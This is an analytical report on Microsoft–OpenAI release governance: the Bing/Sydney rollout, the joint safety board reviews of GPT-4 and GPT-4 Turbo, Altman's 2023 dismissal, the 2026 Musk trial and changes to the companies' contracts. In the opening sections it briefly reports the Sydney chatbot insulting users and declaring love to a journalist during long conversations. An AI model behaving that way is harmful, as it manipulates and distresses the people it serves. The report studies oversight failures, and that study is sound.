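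The limit kept users away from the conditions in which the model behaved worst, without making the model itself any safer. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or even agree to the change, because the limit was in Microsoft's software, between the user and the model. A host that controls the product can make this kind of change within hours, and doing so is usually better than shutting down the whole service. But it works only for faults that depend on how people use the product. If the early GPT-4 had been good at writing malicious software, a user could have obtained some with a single message.

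Microsoft also never withdrew the chatbot. Suspending it for a month would not have been outlandish, since the preview was limited and a front page was full of the chatbot's messages. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company was still testing the chatbot and gathering feedback on how to improve it.

This is partly right, because the company's testers will not think of everything that a million strangers will try, such as two-hour conversations about the chatbot's hidden desires. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney on the public in India, where at least one user had complained on the company's own forum about exactly this kind of behaviour, and the team had not seen the post. The limit on conversation length needed no research or new technology. If someone on the Bing team had read the complaint in November and looked into it, the team could have set the limit before the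 launch, assuming that the Indian user's conversation had gone wrong for the same reason.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* cited the two episodes together as a reason to question Microsoft's ethics in releasing the chatbot so early, and The Decoder concluded that the company knew about the flaws and launched anyway. The evidence better supports carelessness. A complaint in a support forum does not necessarily reach the people who decide on a launch, and Parakhin would have been foolish to boast of having received no complaints if he had known of a public one.

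### What Microsoft tested, and whether the joint board approved

In its documentation of how it prepared the new Bing, Microsoft distinguishes red teaming, or adversarial testing by experts, from systematic measurement, which is meant to establish how often a known failure occurs. Experts who spend a day trying to provoke a model will succeed, but their success is little help in estimating how many ordinary users will run into the same behaviour. A company needs numbers for that, or at least a reliable way of collecting complaints. In Sydney's case, Parakhin's "zero negative feedback" was in effect a measurement, and it was wrong because the team had not counted properly.

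The sequence Microsoft described to the British government, from tests of the underlying model to a limited preview, is respectable. The description leaves out what the testers found, whether anyone proposed limiting the length of conversations before the launch, and how Microsoft weighed OpenAI's warnings.

It is also unclear whether the joint board approved the launch. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, that the new Bing had been using an early version of the model for the previous five weeks. The rule about review before the first release or downstream deployment should therefore have applied in February. In its submission that October, Microsoft included GPT-4 among the models the joint board had reviewed but gave no date. If the review took place shortly before OpenAI's announcement in March, it came too late for the Bing launch.

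Shaw's statement of June 2024 is the only direct claim that somebody approved the February version, but it is weak evidence. He credited the approval to a predecessor of the safety board, while Microsoft has said that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. These accounts could both be true if the companies had a process in 2021 and only later gave it a formal board with that name, but it would then be unclear what Microsoft failed to consult in India. Shaw also made the statement alongside a denial that the company had to retract.

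### Was a small test worth a review?

The obvious defence of the India test is that a review in 2022 would have protected the public from very little. The test reached a limited number of people through a chatbot in a search engine, and the worst known result was that somebody received insulting messages. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before its public release and found no great danger, even in areas such as biological weapons. Hundreds of millions of people have since used GPT-4 and better models.

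Campbell accepted much of this but argued that the precedent mattered. A company that will one day have to review a dangerous model needs a process that people already follow, and it will not get one by skipping the process whenever a model seems harmless. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, took the same position on a later OpenAI model, testifying that directors cannot accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe.

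A more basic problem with the defence is that it relies on what people learned afterwards. In 2022 the only way to know that the model was not very dangerous was to examine it, which was the review's job. Staff who skip a review because they are confident the model is harmless have in effect carried out their own, in private and without the partner. The small size of the test is a better argument. A fault does less damage among a few thousand users than among millions, and a sensible rule might let small trials through with a lighter check. But Microsoft has not claimed that such an exception existed or that it asked for one, and the people in the trial had not agreed to be in it. Madhyamam reports that they did not know they were using GPT-4.

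Thezvi argues that the India episode also helped embed the idea of Sydney in later models' training text. This argument seems stronger for the February launch, which led to far more published text about Sydney than a little-read forum post did.

The harder objection to Campbell's position is that a review might have achieved nothing. If Shaw was right, reviewers approved the version of GPT-4 that went into Bing in February 2023 and declared its love to Roose. The same body would probably have approved it in 2022. A partial answer is that a review in 2022 would at least have left the companies with a document about Sydney's behaviour and people responsible for following it up. Instead, the results from India went nowhere, and the team launched the product believing that no one had complained. On balance Campbell has the better argument, though this case shows more clearly how easily users'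 experience was lost without a review than what a review would have prevented.

### Who could have stopped Sydney

The right to decide on the India test seems to have belonged to the joint board. GPT-4 qualified for the board's review, and the test seems to have been the first time the public could use the model. Microsoft could still argue that a limited trial is not a deployment, and the companies have not published the contract that might settle the point. Only Microsoft was able to start the test, because the model ran on its machines and in its search engine. Microsoft did so, and nobody is known to have stopped it. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the joint board learned of the test and took no action.

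The February launch differed from the India test mainly in that Microsoft had the right to proceed. Bing was Microsoft's product, and the company could decide when to launch it once the joint board had cleared the model. OpenAI could advise, and reportedly did. Only Microsoft could switch the chatbot off or change it, and it chose to change it after newspapers reported how it was behaving.

OpenAI had some leverage because Microsoft wanted each improvement to the model. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in March 2023 that Bing would benefit as OpenAI updated GPT-4. OpenAI might have withheld those updates, if its contract allowed it, but it would have risked a quarrel with the company that had just promised it billions of dollars and supplied nearly all its computers. Even without the updates, Bing would have kept running the early version.

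## GPT-4 approvals, GPT-4 Turbo and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had the authority to overrule Altman, and to dismiss him if he let anyone go around the joint board, but to use it they had to know what the joint board had decided. The outside directors had jobs elsewhere and relied mostly on Altman and his staff to tell them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley, who became a director in 2018, was at first cautiously optimistic about having a nonprofit's directors control a business with outside investors. She believed this structure would help OpenAI resist pressure from those investors, but it could only work if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed.

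### Three features, one approval

In the winter of 2022, while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, Altman reportedly told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to the model. Director Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, later found that the joint board had approved only one. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published this account in March 2025 in an excerpt from a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and thezvi's *OpenAI #12* give the same numbers, but both summarize Hagey's excerpt and add no evidence.

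An added feature may need its own approval for the same reason a new product does. Tests of the model alone do not cover, for example, access to a user's email.

In May 2024, before Hagey's article appeared, Toner made a similar complaint on a podcast, saying that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). Her complaint therefore predates the trial, but it does not independently confirm Hagey's account, because Toner may well have been Hagey's source for this part of the story.

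Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A misunderstanding is possible here. GPT-4 had to go through the joint board, and a busy chief executive might have assumed that its approval covered whatever his engineers were adding to the model. He might also have reported approvals that he expected within days. But he was wrong about two of the three approvals, which is a lot on a subject where the directors could not easily correct him.

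The incorrect report would not by itself have released an unapproved feature to users, since the joint board could still refuse. But if someone had released one of the two unapproved features anyway, directors who believed the report would have seen no reason to object.

The joint board could have prevented this by sending the directors a note after each decision, or the directors could have asked Microsoft, whose staff also took part in the reviews. Neither practice seems to have existed, because the error came to light only when one director looked into it.

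Even accurate reports would have been only as useful to the directors as the safety reviews they described. In her deposition for the trial, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, meaning that nobody had a settled way to test them for safety. She relied on the safety board's results as a director, and described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom.

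OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the directors in advance. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that they expressed extreme concern about the lack of any communication. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner, who has no such ties to Musk, made the same complaint.

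Failing to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release is easier to excuse than falsely claiming an approval. ChatGPT ran on an older model than GPT-4, and few people expected it to become so popular. But the joint board presumably had no say over it, since GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for review. If so, the directors were the only people above Altman who could have questioned the release, and they found out about it afterwards.

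### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's opinion

GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper, updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the joint board to review the model. According to Peters's report, which TechYes (2026) reproduces, Murati asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. His account did not match Altman's, and she had the model reviewed anyway.

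A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No". When a lawyer asked more generally whether she had found him less than candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

The directors had first heard the story from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist and a director. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). He answered questions about the memo under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had checked little of this section. All its screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and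 he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. At the time he had thought he knew whether Altman was for or against a review, but he now realised that he knew this only second-hand.

Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. This might have biased his testimony in OpenAI's favor, but the admission made him look careless, which is a reason to believe it.

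The memo therefore adds little to Murati's testimony. The screenshots add more, because they appear to record what people wrote before the lawsuit. Windows Central describes one, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman indicated that the legal team had said the joint board did not need to review the model. The website also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which could be misread as Kwon defending Altman. According to Thezvi's clearer summary of the same reporting, Kwon denied having said what Altman attributed to him.

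It is still possible that Kwon said the rules could be read to exempt a minor update, and that Altman took this to mean that the update was exempt. People often drop the qualifications when they repeat a lawyer's answer. Murati, who knew both men and had heard both versions, did not think this had happened.

#### Was there a review?

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a more damaging account. The Mendocino Voice reports that he contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Molo asked Schizer to assume this account, and it was not Schizer's role to judge whether it was true. Schizer's opinion that directors cannot accept a skipped review rested on that assumption.

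Murati's testimony supports Molo's claim that Altman misstated the legal advice, but contradicts the claim that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review. She is the better source because she was under oath and, as chief technology officer, was in a position to know what happened to the model. Nothing else in her testimony suggests that she would invent a review to help Altman. Molo was arguing a case, and the judge told the jury that lawyers' questions and statements were not facts. Both accounts could be partly true if the review came late or fell short of what the joint board normally did. On the present evidence, it is still more likely that Altman gave a wrong account of the legal advice than that GPT-4 Turbo went out unreviewed.

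GPT-4 Turbo may not have needed a review at all. It was a new version of a model that the joint board had already seen, and may not have been much more capable. Thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, thinks the decision not to send it to the joint board "was not crazy" and objects only to the misstatement about the lawyers. The joint board was the natural body to decide whether a review was needed, but even Murati, who doubted Altman's answer, took the matter to OpenAI's own lawyer.

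#### OpenAI's replies

In court, OpenAI mostly challenged the evidence for the charge. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about the memo and drew out his admissions about Kwon and the joint board. She also asked him whether he knew that Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and he could only say that Murati had told him so. Altman denied the testimony about his dishonesty in general terms, telling Musk's lawyers that he did not agree with it, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

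OpenAI could also point out that Murati called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and not to undermine her. That supports OpenAI's case, since it means she was not accusing him of putting the public in danger. But the distinction is a weak defence when the management problem was a false statement about a safety review.

Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and current OpenAI director, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so his testimony is relevant to OpenAI's later conduct, but he could not have seen what happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

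The check worked here because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and asked the lawyer. If she had taken him at his word, as a chief technology officer normally might, the model would probably have skipped the review, and the directors would have had no reason to ask about it.

### The dismissal in November 2023

By then the board had shrunk from nine directors to six: Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. In thezvi's view, three of those who had left were allies of Altman, who failed to replace them. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with him.

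The three outside directors were already discussing Altman with Sutskever when they, or D'Angelo alone, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo only to them, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The memo began with the charge that Altman consistently lied, undermined his executives and set them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed.

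The four directors voted on 16 November 2023 to remove Altman and to make Murati interim chief executive. The next day they announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The joint board was one of the directors' concerns. Toner testified that they had no single reason for dismissing Altman, and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. They had learned that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he made no money from it. According to Hagey, he had also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave over an article Toner had written, though McCauley had never said so. Thezvi considers this the worst of the lies, and enough on its own to justify the dismissal.

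Thezvi also rejects the popular story that a faction worried about AI safety had tried to destroy OpenAI, and the testimony mostly supports that rejection. The directors said they could not believe what Altman told them, including what he told them about the joint board's decisions. They did not claim that GPT-4 or any other model was too dangerous to release.

The directors had a respectable case in November 2023, but they prepared it badly. They complained that Altman's second-hand reports were unreliable, yet on GPT-4 Turbo they relied on a second-hand report from Sutskever, who had it from Murati. The memo suggested people they might talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had. Murati later confirmed the main point under oath, so the directors were probably right about the lawyer's opinion.

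The directors also told almost nobody why they had dismissed Altman. According to thezvi, they did not tell even Murati, whom they were asking to run the company, partly because they wanted to hide how much of their information came from her. At one meeting, she and other executives said they would leave unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever recalled that when the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner said this could be consistent with the company's mission. That is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it was unlikely to calm people who were about to lose their jobs.

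Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in such matters. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but nearly all of them, including Murati and Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Altman returned on 22 November. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed (Fortune, 2024).

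### How much Microsoft's weight mattered

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. Lopatto noticed that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses at the trial to confirm that the company had not been present at the events they described. That was a fair point about the winter meeting on GPT-4, but it is less persuasive for the days after Altman's dismissal.

By 18 November, the day after the announcement, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other employees who left. Toner testified that this "changed the calculus" for the directors. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), she said the offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job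 back.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was powerful because Microsoft already had OpenAI's weights, a licence to use them and the computers on which the staff had been working. If Google had offered to hire the same people, they would have had to start again without GPT-4. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI's name and offices while the staff went on with much the same work at a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

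Nadella described the sequence differently, testifying that employees were already planning to quit and that he wanted to stop them from founding a separate company or being recruited elsewhere. He had asked the directors for an explanation but could not get a straight answer. "It's sort of 'amateur city' as far as I'm concerned," he said of their conduct. He said he had wanted to help the directors regain control of their staff because a mass departure would have hurt both companies.

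Considerable evidence supports him. Brockman and a senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, resigned on the day of the announcement. The executives had their own reasons for their ultimatum. Murati, whose complaints had contributed greatly to the dismissal, testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Sutskever said that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Neither described acting on Microsoft's behalf, and Sutskever denied having worried about losing his shares.

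All of these witnesses had a stake in how these events were understood. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so Nadella was unlikely to testify that he had forced a charity to act. Toner was explaining her own defeat, which is more comfortable to attribute to a company the size of Microsoft than to her organization's own staff. However, she claimed only that the offer made an existing threat more believable, which is compatible with Nadella's statement that the threat came first.

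The staff would probably have revolted even without Microsoft, and they might have won, since a developer with no executives and few engineers is worth little. But some of them would have hesitated to resign with nowhere to continue their work, and the directors could have waited longer to see who really left. Microsoft gave the staff somewhere to go, which left the directors much less time. It is fair to say that Microsoft's commercial weight limited the directors' power, but not that it alone brought Altman back.

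That weekend the directors discussed resolving the crisis without Altman, through a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter. He said it failed because of practical obstacles, but could not name them. One may have been Microsoft. According to the New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had found a provision in an earlier Microsoft deal that let Microsoft block mergers. If it was still in force, the directors would have needed the consent of Microsoft, which was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff.

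#### Choosing the new directors

The evidence of Microsoft's influence is stronger for the choice of new directors that followed. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. In text messages that The Verge Today (2026) describes, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a "configuration". Altman said he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they should prepare a "plan b". This is Altman's version of the conversation, but it fits what Nadella later admitted.

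Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Nadella had no legal power over the appointments, but the outgoing directors needed Altman and the staff back, and Altman was negotiating with Nadella at his side, so a veto from Nadella was hard to ignore.

Nadella said he proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He thought it was whether the directors were mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. That was a reasonable lesson from that week, but a poor answer to the old directors' complaint, part of which was that they had received false information about safety reviews. Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher, was among the employees who worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

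The new directors set up a special committee under Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. The New Yorker's reporters found that the investigation had been narrow and had produced no written report. Altman told them he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". If that person is right, some of the new directors had to judge Altman's reports without fully knowing why the previous board had stopped believing them.

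### A verdict about the deadline

Much of the evidence on these episodes is available only because Musk sued. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and given it $38 million. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 and lasted about three weeks.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The law gave him two or three years to file, depending on the claim. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. This also cleared Microsoft, whose liability depended on OpenAI's. Musk said he would appeal.

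OpenAI won the case, but not on the merits, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misreported the approvals for GPT-4 or the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled these questions, because the claims were about a charity's purpose and money, and Musk's lawyers used the safety reviews mainly to argue that Altman could not be trusted.

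At the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft asked Altman what rights the company would get to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities, if OpenAI chose not to sell it. Altman replied that Microsoft could commercialise the technology only to the extent that OpenAI did so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI held some research back for safety reasons, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either". On that account, OpenAI's directors could keep a dangerous model out of Microsoft's products by keeping it out of OpenAI's own. Whatever the contract's terms in 2022, Microsoft was able to make GPT-4 available to users in India before OpenAI had released it to anyone.

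## How the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts changed from 2019 to 2026

Altman's claim that Microsoft gets nothing OpenAI holds back concerns a contract that the two companies have rewritten several times since 2019. Little of the wording is public, and outsiders know it mostly from the companies' announcements, exhibits in Musk's lawsuit and leaks. The known terms cover money, computing power and intellectual property (IP), which here means rights to OpenAI's models and the methods behind them. None of these terms gives either company a vote on the other's releases, but several affect releases because they determine who has a copy of a model and where it may run.

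### 2019: a licence and a veto on mergers

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. OpenAI had just moved its commercial work into a "capped-profit" company, which the nonprofit controlled and which limited how much investors could earn. Microsoft received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and became its exclusive cloud supplier. Nearly every copy of OpenAI's models therefore ran on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft could in practice shut those copies down.

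Microsoft also gained a say in OpenAI's structure. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, describes an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 on "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the others could not approve anything without it.

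The decisions GeekWire lists do not include releasing a model. The veto on mergers mattered to safety because of a pledge in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018. OpenAI pledged that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, Dario Amodei had argued for this "merge and assist" clause and made it his top safety demand during the Microsoft deal. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

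His objection makes sense. The pledge would apply only when a rival, perhaps one as unwelcome to Microsoft as Google, was about to beat OpenAI. If OpenAI then kept its word, Microsoft would lose more than any other investor, so a pledge that depended on Microsoft's consent was not worth much.

Still, the veto blocked only part of the pledge. OpenAI could have stopped training and releasing competing models without merging with anyone, and it could probably have shared its safety research with the rival. But it needed Microsoft's consent to hand over the company itself, with its staff and money, and Amodei seems to have had such a handover in mind. The pledge was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The companies have not announced whether Microsoft still has its veto.

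Microsoft could also influence launches when no contract clause gave it a say. Murati's notes from 2022 record that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see it before Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT's paid version would start. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month, but asked whether Nadella had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella replied that sooner was best, and the subscription went on sale on 1 February. Microsoft did not set the date, since Altman had his own reason to hurry: OpenAI was short of capacity and turning users away. But he had offered to adjust the launch for an investor with no known right to a say in it.

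### Before 2025: OpenAI's right to declare AGI

One term in the early contracts favoured OpenAI. OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI if OpenAI ever built it. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which matches the definition in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word.

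OpenAI's directors would declare when the company had reached AGI. Accounts differ on what would have happened next. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes Microsoft's commercial rights as becoming void. GeekWire reports that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. GeekWire's narrower version fits better with a licence for "pre-AGI" technology, since a later model reaching AGI would not turn the models OpenAI had already licensed into AGI.

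OpenAI could have used the clause to keep a new model out of Microsoft's products, but not to withdraw a model Microsoft already had. If the directors had declared AGI in 2024 because of a new model, Microsoft could not have put that model into Copilot, but it could have kept using GPT-4 in Bing.

It was also poorly suited to most dangers. A model can be very good at breaking into computer systems but mediocre at most paid work, and in that case the directors would have had nothing to declare. They could have stretched the definition, but Microsoft would surely have gone to court.

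By 2023 the definition of AGI had apparently moved even further from safety. The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Under that definition, the directors could not end Microsoft's rights until OpenAI was able to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. This is sensible protection for an investor but close to useless as a safety measure, because a model can be very harmful without being very profitable.

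### October 2025: a panel of experts and "appropriate safety guardrails"

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but that its approval rights covered the conversion. A large investment led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, so OpenAI could have lost that money if Microsoft had withheld its approval.

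Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 and published the same summary of its terms (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). The agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI's directors lost the power to decide alone whether the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI can still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts must verify the declaration. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what test the panel would apply.

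Declaring AGI also came to have less effect on the contract. Once the panel had verified a declaration, Microsoft's rights would stop being exclusive, and it would lose access to OpenAI's research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, which now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Microsoft had good reason to want this change, since OpenAI could otherwise have escaped the deal by declaring AGI whenever it suited. But the change removed the only known term that let OpenAI refuse Microsoft a new model because of its capabilities.

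The companies added that Microsoft would have the post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", the only reference to safety in the list of terms. The phrase might oblige Microsoft to run such models with filters and monitoring, allow OpenAI to deliver only a restricted version, or even refer to a joint review. The companies did not specify in the announcement who judges what is appropriate or what happens if they disagree, which anyone relying on the phrase to stop a deployment would need to know. On its face, the phrase does not apply to any model before AGI, however dangerous. That would leave out Astra, which OpenAI rated as having critical cyber capabilities in 2026 while preparing to release it.

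The terms on research are the most relevant to a model that OpenAI keeps to itself. Microsoft's rights to research last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first, and the companies defined research to include "models intended for internal deployment or research only". The weights of other models do not count as research, so Microsoft's rights to those run through 2032. A model's category therefore depends on how OpenAI intends to use it. If OpenAI decided that a new model was too dangerous to sell and used it only internally, the model would apparently count as research, and Microsoft would have rights of some kind to it.

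This is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony that Microsoft would get nothing OpenAI held back. Both could be true if Microsoft is allowed to study such a model but not to sell it. Altman was also answering a question about AGI, and the companies had amended the agreement again before he testified. Judged by the October terms alone, his answer was too strong.

The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". The companies wrote that OpenAI was "now" able to do this, which suggests that it had previously needed Microsoft's agreement. That would be the closest thing to a Microsoft veto on release in the known terms, though the motive was probably commercial, since an exclusive licence to a model loses its value when the model is free. The companies did not publish the criteria, so it is unclear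 whether they set a minimum or a maximum level of capability. A maximum would make more sense for safety, because neither company can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

### April 2026: OpenAI's products on any cloud

OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon Web Services for computing power six days after the October agreement closed. It could now rent Amazon's machines, but for the time being it still had to keep most of its API business on Azure.

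On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement explaining what had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep nothing from one request to the next. This applied even to requests that came through OpenAI's work with Amazon. Amazon could have stopped passing on such requests, but it did not control the copy of the model that answered them, which ran on Microsoft's machines.

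The arrangement lasted two months. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft again used identical terms to announce the amended agreement of 27 April. Under it, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds. The amendment gave it Microsoft's official permission to offer all its products there.

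Microsoft kept a head start, since OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley takes this to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling, while Verdict, a business news site, mentions only technical constraints. The difference could matter for safety. If Microsoft's testers found a serious fault in a new OpenAI model and Microsoft refused to put it on Azure, OpenAI could go straight to Amazon on Foley's reading. On a strictly literal reading, the exception would not apply, because Microsoft could support the model but chose not to, and its refusal might hold up the release everywhere. The companies probably did not intend to give Microsoft a veto, but they announced no deadline after which OpenAI may go ahead without it.

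The April announcement does not mention AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead, and Verdict reports that the amendment removed OpenAI's right to stop the payments on reaching AGI. They are right about the payments, and because Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive, declaring AGI can no longer end its exclusivity. It is less clear whether the limits on Microsoft's research rights have ended. An amendment normally leaves the terms it does not change in force, so these limits may still apply, as may the phrase about guardrails.

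#### Is there any joint review in the new terms?

The October and April announcements and the February statement do not mention joint review of models, the Deployment Safety Board, or any right of one company to object to the other's deployments on safety grounds.

The new agreement more likely than not creates no duty to review models jointly. The summaries do not mention one, although the October list is detailed enough to cover consumer hardware and the code for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The companies also had a good reason to mention a joint review if they had one, because the attorneys general of two states had spent months examining how the restructured OpenAI would handle safety. Still, the summaries were written for customers and investors, and might leave out a routine that safety staff follow.

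### OpenAI's own power to stop a release

While the contracts were giving each company more freedom to act alone, OpenAI was adding checks on its own decisions. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, left release decisions to OpenAI's leaders but gave its directors the right to reverse them. On paper, that could include withdrawing a model already on sale.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body and spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards. That September it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major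 models, and the committee would receive reports on models after release. The committee and the full board shared the power to delay a release. OpenAI did not mention a power to order a withdrawal.

#### The attorneys general's conditions

The 2025 restructuring put this arrangement at risk because OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, which would have left the committee's place uncertain. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

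The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.

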